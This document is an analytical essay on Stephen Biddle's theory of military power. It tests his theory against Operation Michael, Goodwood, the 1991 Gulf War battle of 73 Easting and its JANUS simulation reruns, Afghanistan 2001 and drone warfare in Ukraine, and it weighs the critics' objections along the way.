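Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991), in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, had already used a model of this kind and found no minimum density of troops that a defender needs however small the attacking army is. Many analysts of NATO's defence had thought there was one, usually about one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres of front. Thinner defences do favour the attacker, but how much depends on the attacker's numbers and on both sides' weapons and doctrine. Biddle and colleagues concluded that a defender who adapted could hold even at very low densities, provided that the attacking forces shrank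 as well.

They tested their equations with controlled experiments in JANUS, a detailed combat simulation from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The experiments show that a simple model can reproduce the results of a complicated one, but they can't show that either matches real combat. Biddle turned to history to test that.

### Operation Michael, March 1918

Biddle picked battles in which his rivals' theories should have done well. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, notes that the conditions seemed to favour explanations based on numbers and technology. Social scientists call such battles critical cases. The reasoning is that a theory that fails under the best conditions for it is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

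The first is Operation Michael, the German offensive of 21 March to 9 April 1918 against the British line near the Somme. Machine guns and artillery dominated the battlefield, and the Germans had very few tanks. If weapons had caused the deadlock, or if an attacker needed a large numerical advantage, the offensive should have failed as earlier ones had.

The Tank Museum's *Operation Michael* puts the German force at three armies with 45 divisions and 6,608 artillery pieces. The Dupuy Institute's *A Comment On The Importance Of Reserves In Combat* counts 74 divisions, probably because it includes divisions further back. The two British armies facing them had 26 infantry divisions, so the Germans had between 1.7 and 2.8 divisions for each British one, depending on the count. Both ratios are below the 3 to 1 that the old rule requires. The weaker British army, the Fifth, had 12 divisions on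 about 68 kilometres of front, or one for every 5.6 kilometres. This was about five times the density that Cold War analysts later considered the minimum, though Cold War divisions had weapons with much longer reach.

About a quarter of the German infantry belonged to specialised assault units. According to World History Encyclopedia's *German Spring Offensive*, these stormtroopers carried light machine guns and had orders to attack only the weakest points, bypass strong ones, cut communications and reach supply depots in the rear. A second wave dealt with the positions they had bypassed, and a third stood ready to hold the trenches against a counterattack. The British defence was shallow, with too many troops near the front and too few in reserve, so there was little to stop the Germans once they broke through.

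In 1918, the Germans advanced up to 64 kilometres and took over 75,000 prisoners, the Dupuy Institute reports. On the Somme in 1916, the Allies had needed four and a half months to gain about 10 kilometres. But each side suffered roughly a quarter of a million casualties in the German offensive. The Germans captured nothing of value, according to 1914-1918-online, and neither destroyed the British army nor separated it from the French. By the afternoon of the second day, three French divisions had arrived by road, according to *1918 German offensives*, and more reserves came by rail. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, credits the early success mainly to infiltration tactics and blames the failure on broken terrain and the lack of a goal after the breakthrough.

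Michael is good evidence that methods could break the deadlock without new machines, but the Germans were also helped by their greater numbers and by thick fog on the first morning, which concealed the attackers whatever their skill. Biddle considers both explanations and still regards the combination of German methods and a shallow British defence as decisive. The aftermath also fits his theory, since the defenders' reserves eventually arrived in time to stop the advance.

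### Operation Goodwood, July 1944

For his second case, Biddle chose a battle with the opposite conditions. By 1944 attackers had tanks, radios and aircraft, which many historians credit with restoring movement to war. The British had all of these and a large numerical advantage in Operation Goodwood, when they tried to push out of their Normandy bridgehead near Caen from 18 to 20 July.

According to HistoryNet, the British had three tank divisions with 1,200 tanks, and five infantry divisions, against several thousand German infantry, 330 tanks and assault guns, 150 anti-tank guns, and 350 mortars and artillery pieces. The British outnumbered the Germans by more than 3 to 1 in tanks, 3 to 1 in infantry and nearly 4 to 1 in artillery, and heavy bombers struck the German positions first. British intelligence believed the defences were no more than 8 kilometres deep.

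The German defences were considerably deeper, with camouflaged guns and strong reserves. The Germans were also expecting the attack. Major General Michael Reynolds reports that a German air commander had predicted it accurately two days earlier, in a message that the British intercepted. The three tank divisions had to enter a narrow corridor one behind another, so most of their tanks could not fire at the start. The leading tanks crossed open fields without enough infantry to clear the villages, from which German guns could cover the ground between. Critics said afterwards that mobile infantry travelling with the tanks might have taken villages such as Cagny quickly. Weapons and Warfare finds both strengths and weaknesses in that argument.

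The British gained about 11 kilometres but did not break through. War History Online's *Operation Goodwood* puts Allied losses at 5,537 men and 400 tanks, a third of all British armour in France. Mechanics could repair some of those tanks, so the permanent loss was smaller. Montgomery, who commanded the Allied ground forces, later maintained that he had meant to draw German armour away from the Americans further west. The Americans did break through a week later, so by that measure Goodwood partly succeeded. Biddle rejects the idea that Montgomery's aim explains the result, and it would not explain the heavy tank losses in any case.

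Posen's *Breakthroughs* (2009), a study of five armoured battles in 1944, comes close to Biddle's view. The British attackers had almost every material advantage but made mistakes in nearly everything else, while the Germans did most things well. Posen considers this about as good a real-world test as one could find of whether material superiority is enough against a competent opponent, and it was not enough. But he grants that the terrain may have doomed the attack, and that on better ground, with some luck, the British might have won by superior resources alone, though he doubts it. The Germans also had much better tanks and anti-tank guns, so technology didn't favour the attackers in every respect.

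Posen wanted to compare Goodwood with a battle in which a materially superior attacker did most things right against a competent defender. The nearest example was Cobra, the American breakthrough that followed, but the German commander made several uncharacteristic mistakes. Goodwood therefore shows that the British needed more than equipment, but it doesn't show that they would have broken through with better methods.

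In both battles, the Germans fought more skilfully, but they also had other strengths, such as experienced officers. Because both cases involve the same army, Biddle's design can't separate its tactical methods from everything else that made it effective.

### Tests on larger numbers of battles

In his statistical chapter, Biddle used three datasets covering wars, battles and weapons technology. He had no direct data on methods, so he tested other predictions of his theory. For example, if the gap between skilled and unskilled armies is growing, results should have become more varied over the century, with more victories won with very few losses alongside bloody ones. He reports that the evidence contradicted most of the predictions he could test from theories based on numbers and technology, and fully or mostly supported most of his own. But he had to use indicators such as a country's identity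 to stand in for its methods, and these also reflect wealth, education and much else.

*What Determines Military Victory?* (Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz, 2012) tests the modern system. Any such test has to separate the effects of an army's methods from those of the state behind it, which is difficult because the state's characteristics may determine the methods. For example, fear of a coup may stop a ruler from giving junior officers the freedom that the system requires. A statistical link between the system and victory could then reflect stable politics as much as good tactics.

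Historians may also describe the winner's methods more favourably because they know who won, which would make any measure of good methods look more powerful than it is.

### Objections to the theory

In June 2005 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a roundtable on Biddle's book, with reviews by Eliot Cohen, Lawrence Freedman, Martin van Creveld, and Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen, and a reply by Biddle. In *Evolution or Revolution?*, Horowitz and Rosen (2005) called the book "a major contribution to the analysis of military power". They added that political scientists build theories on power but often make little effort to understand where it comes from.

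One objection to Biddle's theory is its narrow scope. He deliberately leaves out war at sea and considers aircraft only for their effect on ground fighting, where he argues that they can slow skilled forces and inflict losses on them but can't reliably eliminate them. This limit is fair, but it reduces what the theory can explain. Ships can't take cover in villages or ditches as ground troops can, and a country such as the United States depends heavily on ships and aircraft.

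His decision to leave out leadership is harder to defend. In Operation Michael, troops with excellent tactics broke through but then had no clear objective, which was a failure of their high command. Good tactical habits can't make up for that kind of failure. But much of the modern system consists of such habits, which thousands of soldiers have to learn through training, and even a brilliant commander can't supply them by making better decisions at headquarters. Evidence for the value of the system is therefore only partly evidence for the value of good judgment.

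Biddle argues that armies can adapt too much to new technology as well as too little, and that those who saw a revolution in the Gulf War had mistaken Iraq's poor tactics for a change in the nature of war. But he accepts that his theory would be overturned if weapons and sensors could reliably find and destroy any target, whatever the terrain and however well it was hiding. In 2004 he saw no sign that this was close. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* (2017) argued that advances in sensors since then justified revisiting the question, and drones have since made constant surveillance of a battlefield much cheaper.

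## How skill and technology multiply each other: Iraq 1991 and Afghanistan 2001

Most early accounts of the 1991 Gulf War credited the coalition's victory to technology. The coalition had stealth aircraft, guided bombs and satellite navigation, and it drove a large Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about six weeks with very few casualties of its own. Rochlin and Demchak describe widespread enthusiasm for high-tech weapons, but also the objection that after the first few days the air and ground wars both looked rather like structured training exercises. *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (The Diplomat, 2018) reports that a Chinese military encyclopedia drew lessons from the war about the electromagnetic spectrum, air attack, deception and logistics, but left out the superior skill of the coalition's troops.

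Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, asked why the coalition had lost so few people. Of its 795,000 troops, 240 died, or about one in 3,300. Israel's 1967 victory had been the model of a war won with few casualties, yet its loss rate was more than ten times the coalition's. Germany's rate in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940 was more than twenty times the coalition's, and the US Marines' rate at Tarawa in 1943 was about a thousand times as high.

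These comparisons are rough, because many of the 795,000 never met an Iraqi soldier. But the low losses of the units that did most of the fighting are just as hard to explain. The American-led VII Corps attacked the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, and destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers. It lost 47 dead and no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

### Why no single cause is enough

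Many Iraqi crews survived the bombing and fought back, although the usual explanation was that air power had destroyed or demoralised the Iraqi army before the ground war began. Bombing destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre, but under 24 per cent of the Republican Guard's. Biddle estimates that 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. He estimates that the crews of at least 600 other vehicles and 600 tanks fought back, more tanks than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944 (fewer than 500).

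Better tanks don't explain it either. The US Army's M1A1 had composite armour, a 120 mm gun that fired dense depleted uranium rounds, and thermal sights, which detect heat and so work through darkness, dust and smoke. Most of the Marines' tanks were M60A1s from the 1960s with none of these, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in total and as a share of their strength. At the National Training Center in California, visiting American units with M1A1s fight mock battles against a resident force that plays an enemy with Soviet-type T-72 tanks. The resident force almost always wins. It has the advantage of fighting on the same ground all year, but its results still show that a skilled force can beat one with better equipment.

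The decisive battles were frontal attacks on prepared positions, from the direction the defenders expected. They came at the end of the "left hook", the wide sweep through the desert around the Iraqi flank that others credited with the coalition's success. The coalition also did not need to outnumber the Iraqis where it attacked. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Republican Guard brigade of about the same size, which held a front of less than 10 kilometres. The Americans destroyed it in 40 minutes without losing a soldier.

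Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, argued that the main cause was that most Iraqi soldiers had little or no intention of fighting. The remnants of one company surrendered to a newspaper reporter from Virginia. American commanders believed that they faced about 545,000 troops, but a congressional report later put the number at the start of the ground war at 183,000. Many Iraqi soldiers had gone home on leave and never returned.

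This describes the conscripts near the border well, as Biddle accepts, but the Republican Guard behaved differently. Some of its infantry hid until American vehicles had driven past and then fired rockets at them from behind, and few of its troops surrendered while their equipment still worked. The Guard fought badly, but the Arab armies of 1967, the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982 also fought badly and inflicted far higher losses. Nobody has measured the gap in skill in any of these wars, so it might have been wider in 1991, but Biddle argues that nobody has shown that it was.

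Biddle proposes that some of the causes of the coalition's low losses in 1991 strengthened each other, because he thinks their separate effects are too weak to explain the result. In 1967 the Arab armies had 2,250 tanks and destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, the 1,200 Iraqi vehicles that fought, by Biddle's lowest estimate, would have destroyed 160 coalition vehicles, but they destroyed about 40. Bombing and surrender explain part of the difference from 1967, because they reduced the number of Iraqis who fought. Better ground weapons, greater skill and larger numbers, which each look weak when examined separately, would have to explain the remaining factor of at least four.

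### The Battle of 73 Easting

His main example is the Battle of 73 Easting, fought on the afternoon of 26 February 1991 and named after a north-south line on American maps because the desert had no place names. Three troops (company-sized units) of the 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment were scouting ahead of VII Corps in a sandstorm when they ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard's Tawakalna division. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) counts 28 M1A1 tanks and 37 Bradleys, lightly armoured infantry vehicles with anti-tank missiles, against 91 Iraqi tanks and infantry vehicles. Crews using ordinary optical sights could usually see 400 to 600 metres, while the Americans' thermal sights let them see 1,500 metres or more.

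Captain H.R. McMaster's troop, with 9 tanks and 12 Bradleys, attacked at once and hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The neighbouring troops did much the same. After dark the Iraqis counterattacked in several waves, and the Americans drove them off. In all, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and suffered about 600 casualties. The Americans lost one soldier and one Bradley to Iraqi fire, and a second Bradley to friendly fire.

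American gunners hit with 85 per cent of their shots, at distances of up to 2,000 metres, better than they did on peacetime firing ranges. The Iraqis helped them by making several basic mistakes. They had parked their tanks on the surface behind heaps of loose sand, instead of digging them into the ground and hiding the soil as Western crews do. The heaps stood out on the flat desert and could not stop a tank round. Some American rounds went through the sand and the vehicle behind it and kept going. The Iraqis had also laid no mines and made almost no use of their artillery.

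They also received no warning. The Americans destroyed the outposts in front of the main position before any of them could report, and the Iraqi commander didn't take their silence as a sign of attack. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles and run to shelters when they heard explosions, and many ran for the shelters when the tanks opened fire. In one sector, 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw anyone shoot back. The weather had grounded the coalition's aircraft that afternoon, so air power helped mainly through the habits the earlier bombing had taught.

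### Re-fighting the battle by computer

Researchers surveyed the battlefield soon afterwards and interviewed the American participants, which gave them a nearly minute-by-minute record of what each vehicle did. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Biddle worked, entered this record into JANUS, the combat simulation he had used in his earlier work on NATO. They could then change one thing at a time and rerun the battle.

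Biddle's base case includes the American advantages and two of the Iraqi mistakes, poor positions and lack of warning. The other runs correct one or both mistakes, remove the thermal sights or the effects of air supremacy, or string the Americans' 68 armoured vehicles out over about 30 kilometres, as a poorly trained unit might do on a long march.

| Run | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American advantage removed | American vehicles lost |
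|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | On the surface | None | None | 2 |
| A | Dug in | Received | None | Almost 50 |
| B | Dug in | None | None | 5 |
| C | On the surface | Received | None | About 2 |
| D | On the surface | Received | Thermal sights | 39 |
| E | On the surface | None | Thermal sights | 16 |
| F | On the surface | None | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 40 |
| G | On the surface | None | Concentrated formation | More than 25 |

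When the Iraqis made neither mistake (run A), the Americans lost over 70 per cent of their vehicles, with the same tanks and skill as before. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30.

In run A, the American thermal sights lose most of their value. Each Iraqi tank waits at the bottom of a ramp dug into the ground, with only the commander's hatch above the surface. The commander watches through binoculars, and the tank drives up the ramp to fire only when he sees a target. The Americans could have seen an exposed tank through the sandstorm at 1,500 metres, but these tanks stay hidden until the two sides are close enough for ordinary sights to work. Warning removes the other American advantage, because it gives the Iraqi crews time to leave their shelters and get back into their tanks.

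### Adding and multiplying

In an additive explanation, each cause has a fixed effect, so if thermal sights save 14 vehicles, they save 14 whatever the enemy does. In a multiplicative explanation, the effect of each cause depends on the level of the others. The simplified formula for an attacker's loss rate in the last section multiplies technology by exposure, so deadlier weapons add far more to the losses of an exposed force than to those of a careful one.

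The runs don't fit an additive explanation. American losses rose by 3 vehicles when the Iraqis dug in without warning, and hardly changed when they had warning but didn't dig in. Adding these effects to the base case predicts a loss of about 5 vehicles when the Iraqis had warning and dug in, but JANUS gave almost 50.

Biddle calls the relationship a nonlinear interaction, which is more accurate than calling it multiplication. Digging in alone multiplied American losses by 2.5 and warning alone by about 1, so multiplying the two effects again predicts losses of 5. With their full set of equipment, the Americans could use either mistake to destroy the brigade, so correcting only one would not save it.

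The value of a technology also depended on which mistake the defender made. Thermal sights saved the Americans only 14 vehicles when the Iraqis were both visible and surprised (runs E and base), because many crews were out of their tanks and even attackers with ordinary sights did fairly well. The sights saved about 37 when the Iraqis were alert but still on the surface (runs D and C). Technology was therefore not always worth more against a less skilled opponent.

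In the economists' terms from the first section, skill and technology were complements for the attacker. In run G, a badly spaced American column lost more than ten times as many vehicles, even against defenders who made both mistakes, so the Americans needed skill to benefit from their equipment. For the defender, skill was a substitute for technology, because the Iraqis in run A made up for much of their lack of thermal sights and aircraft by hiding well and staying alert.

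But a defender facing the full range of American equipment has to be very good. An army that corrected one of the two mistakes gained almost nothing, while correcting both made a large difference. When Biddle removed the thermal sights, the Iraqis could leave their tanks on the surface and still do serious damage, as long as they had warning. So the better the attacker's weapons, the fewer mistakes a defender can make and still do serious damage. These simulation runs are part of Biddle's evidence that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies.

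### How far to trust the simulation

The Americans lost two vehicles in the JANUS base case, and Iraqi fire destroyed one in the real battle. This close match is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it might seem, because the simulated Iraqis rarely got the chance to shoot. Run A depends on what happens when they shoot back at short range from good cover, and the real battle provides almost no evidence about that.

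JANUS also gives every crew American standards of gunnery, maintenance and coordination unless the analyst specifies otherwise. The Iraqis in run A are therefore an almost perfect army with Iraqi equipment. Biddle says this, and adds that the real Republican Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to fight that well. The run estimates the most that skill could have achieved, and is little help in judging what a few weeks of better digging would have done.

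The result also depends on how the analyst models a dug-in tank. In the US Army's version of the run, the improved positions hid the body of each tank but left the turret showing, and the results were close to those of runs B and C, with few American losses. Biddle reasonably regards this as a partial improvement in Iraqi methods, but it means that the most striking number in his table depends on the tanks being dug in deeply enough to hide their turrets too.

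The simulated Americans follow the historical routes whatever happens to them. A real commander who had lost ten vehicles in a few minutes would probably have stopped and called for artillery.

An earlier set of runs, when compared with the real war, suggests that the model made the Iraqis too dangerous. Christenson and Zirkle, who built the scenario from which Biddle's runs developed, simulated the battle in clear weather and found that the two sides lost about the same number of vehicles. Yet Biddle reports that the real battles fought in daylight were just as one-sided as the rest. The difference may be partly because aircraft could fly in good weather, and Christenson and Zirkle left them out. But they also assumed that every Iraqi vehicle had a crew. In their model, American tanks needed 477 rounds, compared with the 125 that the real troops fired, partly because Christenson and Zirkle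 had no data for depleted uranium ammunition.

Their runs do support the idea of interaction, since positioning mattered much more when the Iraqis had thermal sights. Many Iraqi vehicles had been pointing the wrong way, and turning them to face the attack made little difference while only the Americans had the sights. When both sides had them, the Iraqis destroyed nearly two vehicles for each one they lost, even when pointing the wrong way. When they also faced the attack, they destroyed about 65 of the 67 American vehicles in the simulation.

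### The critics

In 1997 the journal *International Security* published three replies to Biddle's article. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered them at length.

Daryl Press thought that the coalition would have won just as easily with either its skill or its technology alone. As evidence that skill was enough, he cited the fighting at the Burqan oilfield in Kuwait, where Marines in older, lightly armoured vehicles beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi al Batin, where American tanks suffered little although they fought at such short range that seeing further was no help. He credited the M1's armour, which he described as nearly invulnerable.

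Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, and that defenders have often stopped clumsy attacks with few losses. The puzzle is how attackers could repeatedly assault prepared positions with so few losses. He calculated that at Wadi al Batin at least 76 Iraqi T-72s had scored between four and eleven hits at point-blank range. Iraqi fire still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. In the Second World War, 70 per cent of German hits on American Sherman tanks struck the sides or rear, so a more skilful defender would probably have hit more tanks there.

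Biddle has the stronger argument about these two battles, but he and Press were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain a lopsided victory, which he considered similar to Israel's in 1967. Biddle wanted to explain a loss rate ten times lower than Israel's. It is quite possible that either skill or technology alone would have won the war, but that only both together could have won it with so few losses. Biddle's reply is consistent with this, since he wrote that the surprise in 1991 was how few people the coalition lost, not that it won.

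In the same reply he made the stronger claim that an Iraqi army with American equipment and its own poor skills would have done about as badly. The runs with thermal sights on both sides don't show whether he was right, because the Iraqis in JANUS had American-quality crews as well as American sights.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts attributed the outcome to "situation awareness", meaning how well each side knew what was happening around it, and to what the nineteenth-century theorist Clausewitz called friction, the accidents and confusion that build up in war and make simple things difficult. They also objected that Biddle had concluded too much from one short battle. Biddle answered that the simulation took up eight pages of a forty-page article, and that he had tested the other explanations against evidence from the whole war. He found their theory too vague to test. In both of their examples,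 Burqan and the Iraqi raid on the Saudi town of Khafji, the Iraqis surprised the coalition at first but still lost.

This is a fair criticism of the theory as they stated it, but it clearly matters to know where the enemy is, as Biddle grants. He sees this knowledge as something skilled people achieve with the right equipment. More equipment does not guarantee it. American commanders invading Iraq in 2003 had 42 times the bandwidth of their predecessors in 1991, but MIT Technology Review describes one Iraqi attack whose size should, in theory, have been clear to them well in advance.

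Thomas Keaney defended air power, arguing that bombing had left the Iraqis unable to move, reinforce or coordinate, and that 73 Easting was unusual because few Iraqi units had massed in a defensive line. Biddle replied that after the ground war began, the Iraqis had moved a blocking force of about five divisions into the path of VII Corps. This force had at least 1,200 armoured vehicles on a front of more than 80 kilometres, and the other battles against it went the same way as 73 Easting. He also doubted that bombing had made the Iraqis incompetent, since they had fought no better in the 1980s against Iran, which posed no serious threat from the air.

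Even so, Biddle's own runs support Keaney on the importance of air power. With thermal sights already gone, removing air supremacy raised American losses from 16 vehicles to 40. Bombing was useful even when it didn't destroy the Republican Guard's tanks, because it kept crews away from them. But the runs don't support the idea that air power would have been enough against troops who had warning and were properly dug in.

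### Afghanistan, 2001

The argument resumed after the American campaign in autumn 2001 against the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, and their al-Qaeda allies. The United States sent a few hundred special forces soldiers and intelligence officers, who joined local militias and directed guided bombs onto Taliban positions. The militias had made little headway for years, but by early December they had taken all the major cities. Many people saw this "Afghan model" as a new way to win wars, with local allies replacing American ground troops.

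Richard Andres, Craig Wills and Thomas Griffith argued in *International Security* in the winter of 2005–06 that precision air power could let allies win even when they were less skilled and less well equipped than the enemy. Defenders who gather to stop a ground attack become good targets for aircraft, but if they scatter to escape the aircraft, they are too thinly spread to stop even a weak ground force. The allies therefore only need to be enough of a threat that the enemy can't ignore them.

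Biddle thought this held only against unskilled defenders. Early in the campaign, Taliban troops often occupied exposed positions that American observers could see from kilometres away, and bombs destroyed many of them before the militias came near. The fighting became harder where better-trained troops, many of them al-Qaeda's foreign fighters, had good cover. At Bai Beche in early November, defenders in old Soviet-built trenches survived more than two days of heavy bombing and drove back a militia attack. The position fell when horsemen rode into it just after the last bombs fell, before the defenders had recovered. South of Kandahar in December, fighters hid in roadside culverts and burned-out vehicles and stayed unseen until they opened fire and stopped an allied advance.

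This comparison holds the attacker's technology nearly constant, because the same aircraft and the same kind of observers faced careless defenders in some places and careful ones in others. The foreign fighters were also more determined and often had better ground, so the comparison isn't clean. Andres, Wills and Griffith could also reply that the allied militias won nearly all these battles in the end. But the militias were skilled too, since they had fought for years and needed good timing to attack right after the bombing. Biddle argued that where the allies were much less capable than the enemy, the enemy fighters who survived the bombing would stop them.

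The clearest evidence comes from Operation Anaconda in March 2002, when American infantry and Afghan allies attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the mountains around the Shah-i-Kot valley. For days beforehand, the Americans had searched an area of about 10 by 10 kilometres with every available reconnaissance system. By Biddle's account, they found fewer than half of the enemy positions they eventually identified. They discovered the rest only after troops were on the ground, in many cases when the fighters inside started shooting.

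## The war in Ukraine as a test

Two decades after Operation Anaconda, thousands of cheap drones search the Ukrainian front every day, and many carry enough explosive to kill the people they find. The methods Biddle describes work largely by keeping soldiers out of sight, so this near-constant surveillance makes Ukraine a harder test of them than any war he studied in *Military Power*.

### Fast and slow advances in 2022 and 2023

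Attacks in Ukraine had such varied results in 2022 that Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, rejected the claim that drones and precision weapons had made large attacks hopeless. Many commentators had made that claim a few months after Russia's invasion in February. Russia captured more than 110,000 square kilometres in the first month, and Ukraine retook more than 50,000 around Kyiv in March and early April. The front then barely moved until September, when Ukrainian troops recaptured more than 6,000 square kilometres near Kharkiv in under two weeks. In their offensive in Kherson, further south, they made little progress for over a month and suffered heavy casualties. Modern weapons were present in all of these battles, and tanks played a large part in both the breakthroughs and the stalemates.

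Biddle attributes the difference mainly to how each side defended. Russia had put its better units into deep, prepared positions in Kherson and left weaker troops to hold a thin line at Kharkiv. Attackers advanced quickly against shallow defences without reserves, and slowly or not at all against deep ones.

By late spring 2023, Russia had deep defences where Ukraine most wanted to attack, and Ukraine's summer offensive failed. Biddle, in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, doubted that drones, satellites and precision weapons explained the failure, because Ukraine had succeeded in 2022 when all of them were present. Others blamed the decision to attack in three places at once, or the attackers' training, which had lasted five weeks for many new units. According to the Modern War Institute's *The Battle of Novodarivka, Part I*, nearly all the Ukrainian brigades eventually led attacks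 with small groups of infantry instead of armoured vehicles, accepting a slower advance to reduce losses.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of methods from that of numbers. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment who has made repeated research trips to the front, reports that some Russian units at Kharkiv had only 25 to 40 per cent of their soldiers. Russia then mobilised about 300,000 people (Kofman 2024, *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*). The line at Kharkiv was thin partly because Russia was short of troops, and the added troops helped make its defences stronger in 2023. Kofman adds that Russian commanders in 2023 insisted on fighting for their forward positions and counterattacking, which led to heavy losses. They stopped the Ukrainian offensive without making the best use of the depth of their defences.

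### Comparisons with the world wars

Heavy tank losses in Ukraine convinced some observers that the tank was obsolete. In August 2023, Biddle answered them in Military Times with figures from earlier wars:

| Army | Period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it had at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Battle of Amiens | Four days in 1918 | 98% |
| Germany | 1943 | 113% |
| Germany | 1944 | 122% |
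| Soviet Union | 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 80% |
| Russia and Ukraine, each | First year and a half of the war | Over 50% |

The rates for Germany and the Soviet Union can exceed 100 per cent because factories kept supplying new tanks during the year.

Critics object that most British tank losses at Amiens were mechanical. Blaber, in *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918*, calls the 1918 tanks inherently unreliable, and also vulnerable to artillery and bad ground. The 98 per cent is therefore a poor measure of what German weapons could do. The figures for 1943 and 1944 are better evidence, and Biddle's argument holds without Amiens.

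A more serious problem is that a loss rate depends on how often an army risks its tanks. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the whole front in the first 24 days of August 2025. In May 2023 it had detected 470 on the southern part of the front alone. Biddle would count this caution as adaptation, but an army that protects its tanks by keeping them away from the fighting loses most of their value. Russia has since resumed using some of them in deliberate attacks.

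Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery, assuming that it caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties and accepting the Ukrainian defence ministry's estimate of the total. By this estimate, Ukrainian guns, many of them guided by drones, had caused about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He considers this a steady rise rather than a revolution. But soldiers in Ukraine are much more spread out than those of 1943, so a round that causes the same number of casualties must be considerably more dangerous to anyone it can reach.

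### The front under drones

The technology used in 2023 was still close to that of 2022, but it soon changed. Drones caused less than 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 per cent in 2025, according to a French study cited in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into its target using a live video feed.

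CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* warns that much of the data behind these percentages comes from drone units, which are competing for resources. A weapon's share of casualties is also a poor measure of how many people are dying, since drones may have killed soldiers whom artillery would otherwise have killed.

Drones have widened the area in which it is dangerous to move. In Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*, a transcript of an April 2026 podcast, Kofman puts the "kill zone" at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line. A Ukrainian corps commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep* (2026) expected it to reach 30 kilometres by the end of the year. In October, Myre's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) described a band of 10 to 20 miles on both sides. The danger varies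 within the zone. Watling found that most FPV kills happen within 3 kilometres of the foremost Ukrainian positions, because the threat of attack has pushed pilots further back.

Both armies have responded by spreading out. Kofman estimates that Ukraine has about 15 soldiers per kilometre of front, and he has often seen nine men hold three positions some 250 metres apart. That is far below the minimum density that Cold War analysts insisted on. It is strong evidence that Biddle and his colleagues were right to reject that minimum, although drones now do much of what infantry did in their model.

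Russian attackers have spread out too. Watling describes groups of two to five soldiers who walk towards Ukrainian positions holding sheets that block their body heat from thermal cameras. A commander watching through a drone directs them by radio. If they get through, others follow until there are enough to disrupt supplies or attack from behind. Kofman says this works badly in winter, when there are no leaves to hide under. Even in summer it has produced no breakthroughs, because a few people on foot cannot exploit a gap before the defenders close it.

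### Surviving under observation

A volunteer soldier's account shows how much concealment can still matter. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) compares two positions a few hundred metres apart near Pokrovsk in January 2025, both facing the same Russian assault. One was an open trench 80 metres long. The first eight men Maurin's platoon sent there were out of action within a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. The other was a pair of holes dug into undergrowth, with three riflemen in each, and it held for ten days. The comparison is imperfect because the Russians already knew where the trench was, but both groups faced the same drones.

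Drones also miss far more often than the videos suggest. Kofman says killing one soldier often takes several drones, and stopping a tank often takes 30 or more. He thinks Ukraine might use 6,000 to 8,000 FPV drones a day. Euromaidan Press reports 418,000 Russian casualties in 2025. If drones caused 80 per cent of them, they caused about 900 a day, or 11 to 15 for every hundred FPV drones used. The calculation combines figures from different years and leaves out other kinds of drone, but the result is not far above Biddle's eight casualties per hundred artillery rounds.

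Each side has found several ways to defend against drones. Jamming can cut the radio link between an FPV drone and its pilot. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but the enemy can still find and attack its pilot. Nets protect supply roads and guns, and small interceptor drones shoot down reconnaissance drones. Watling reports that tanks with added armour can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that mechanics can repair. One Ukrainian platoon had kept the same four captured tanks in service for over a year. These measures have drawbacks, and jamming is the most awkward because it also disrupts the user's own drones.

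A few Ukrainian units combine these measures into an attack that lasts five to ten days. According to Watling, they first shoot down Russian reconnaissance drones and locate the guns, drone pilots and supply routes behind the chosen sector. They strike the guns and pilots and mine the routes, so that the defenders can't replace their losses, and then hit individual positions. FPV drones patrol overhead to stop anyone moving, so the attackers' information stays accurate. Finally, jamming, artillery and guns on remote-controlled vehicles suppress the defenders while infantry arrive in armoured carriers, supported by tanks. The units prefer to attack in bad weather, or at times of day when thermal cameras work poorly. Fresh troops then dig new positions, because the Russians know where the old ones are.

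The tools are new, but the attack relies on suppression, concealment and combined arms, as the modern system did in 1918. Two commanders who use this method told Watling that attackers lose about 5 per cent of their force in successful attacks on good terrain and 10 per cent on bad, compared with up to 50 per cent in unsuccessful assaults by units that don't use it. Watling notes that this sample is small. The comparison is also between successful attacks and failed ones, which would make any method look good. The method also needs a lot of equipment, since an attacking company may require a battalion of supporting units.

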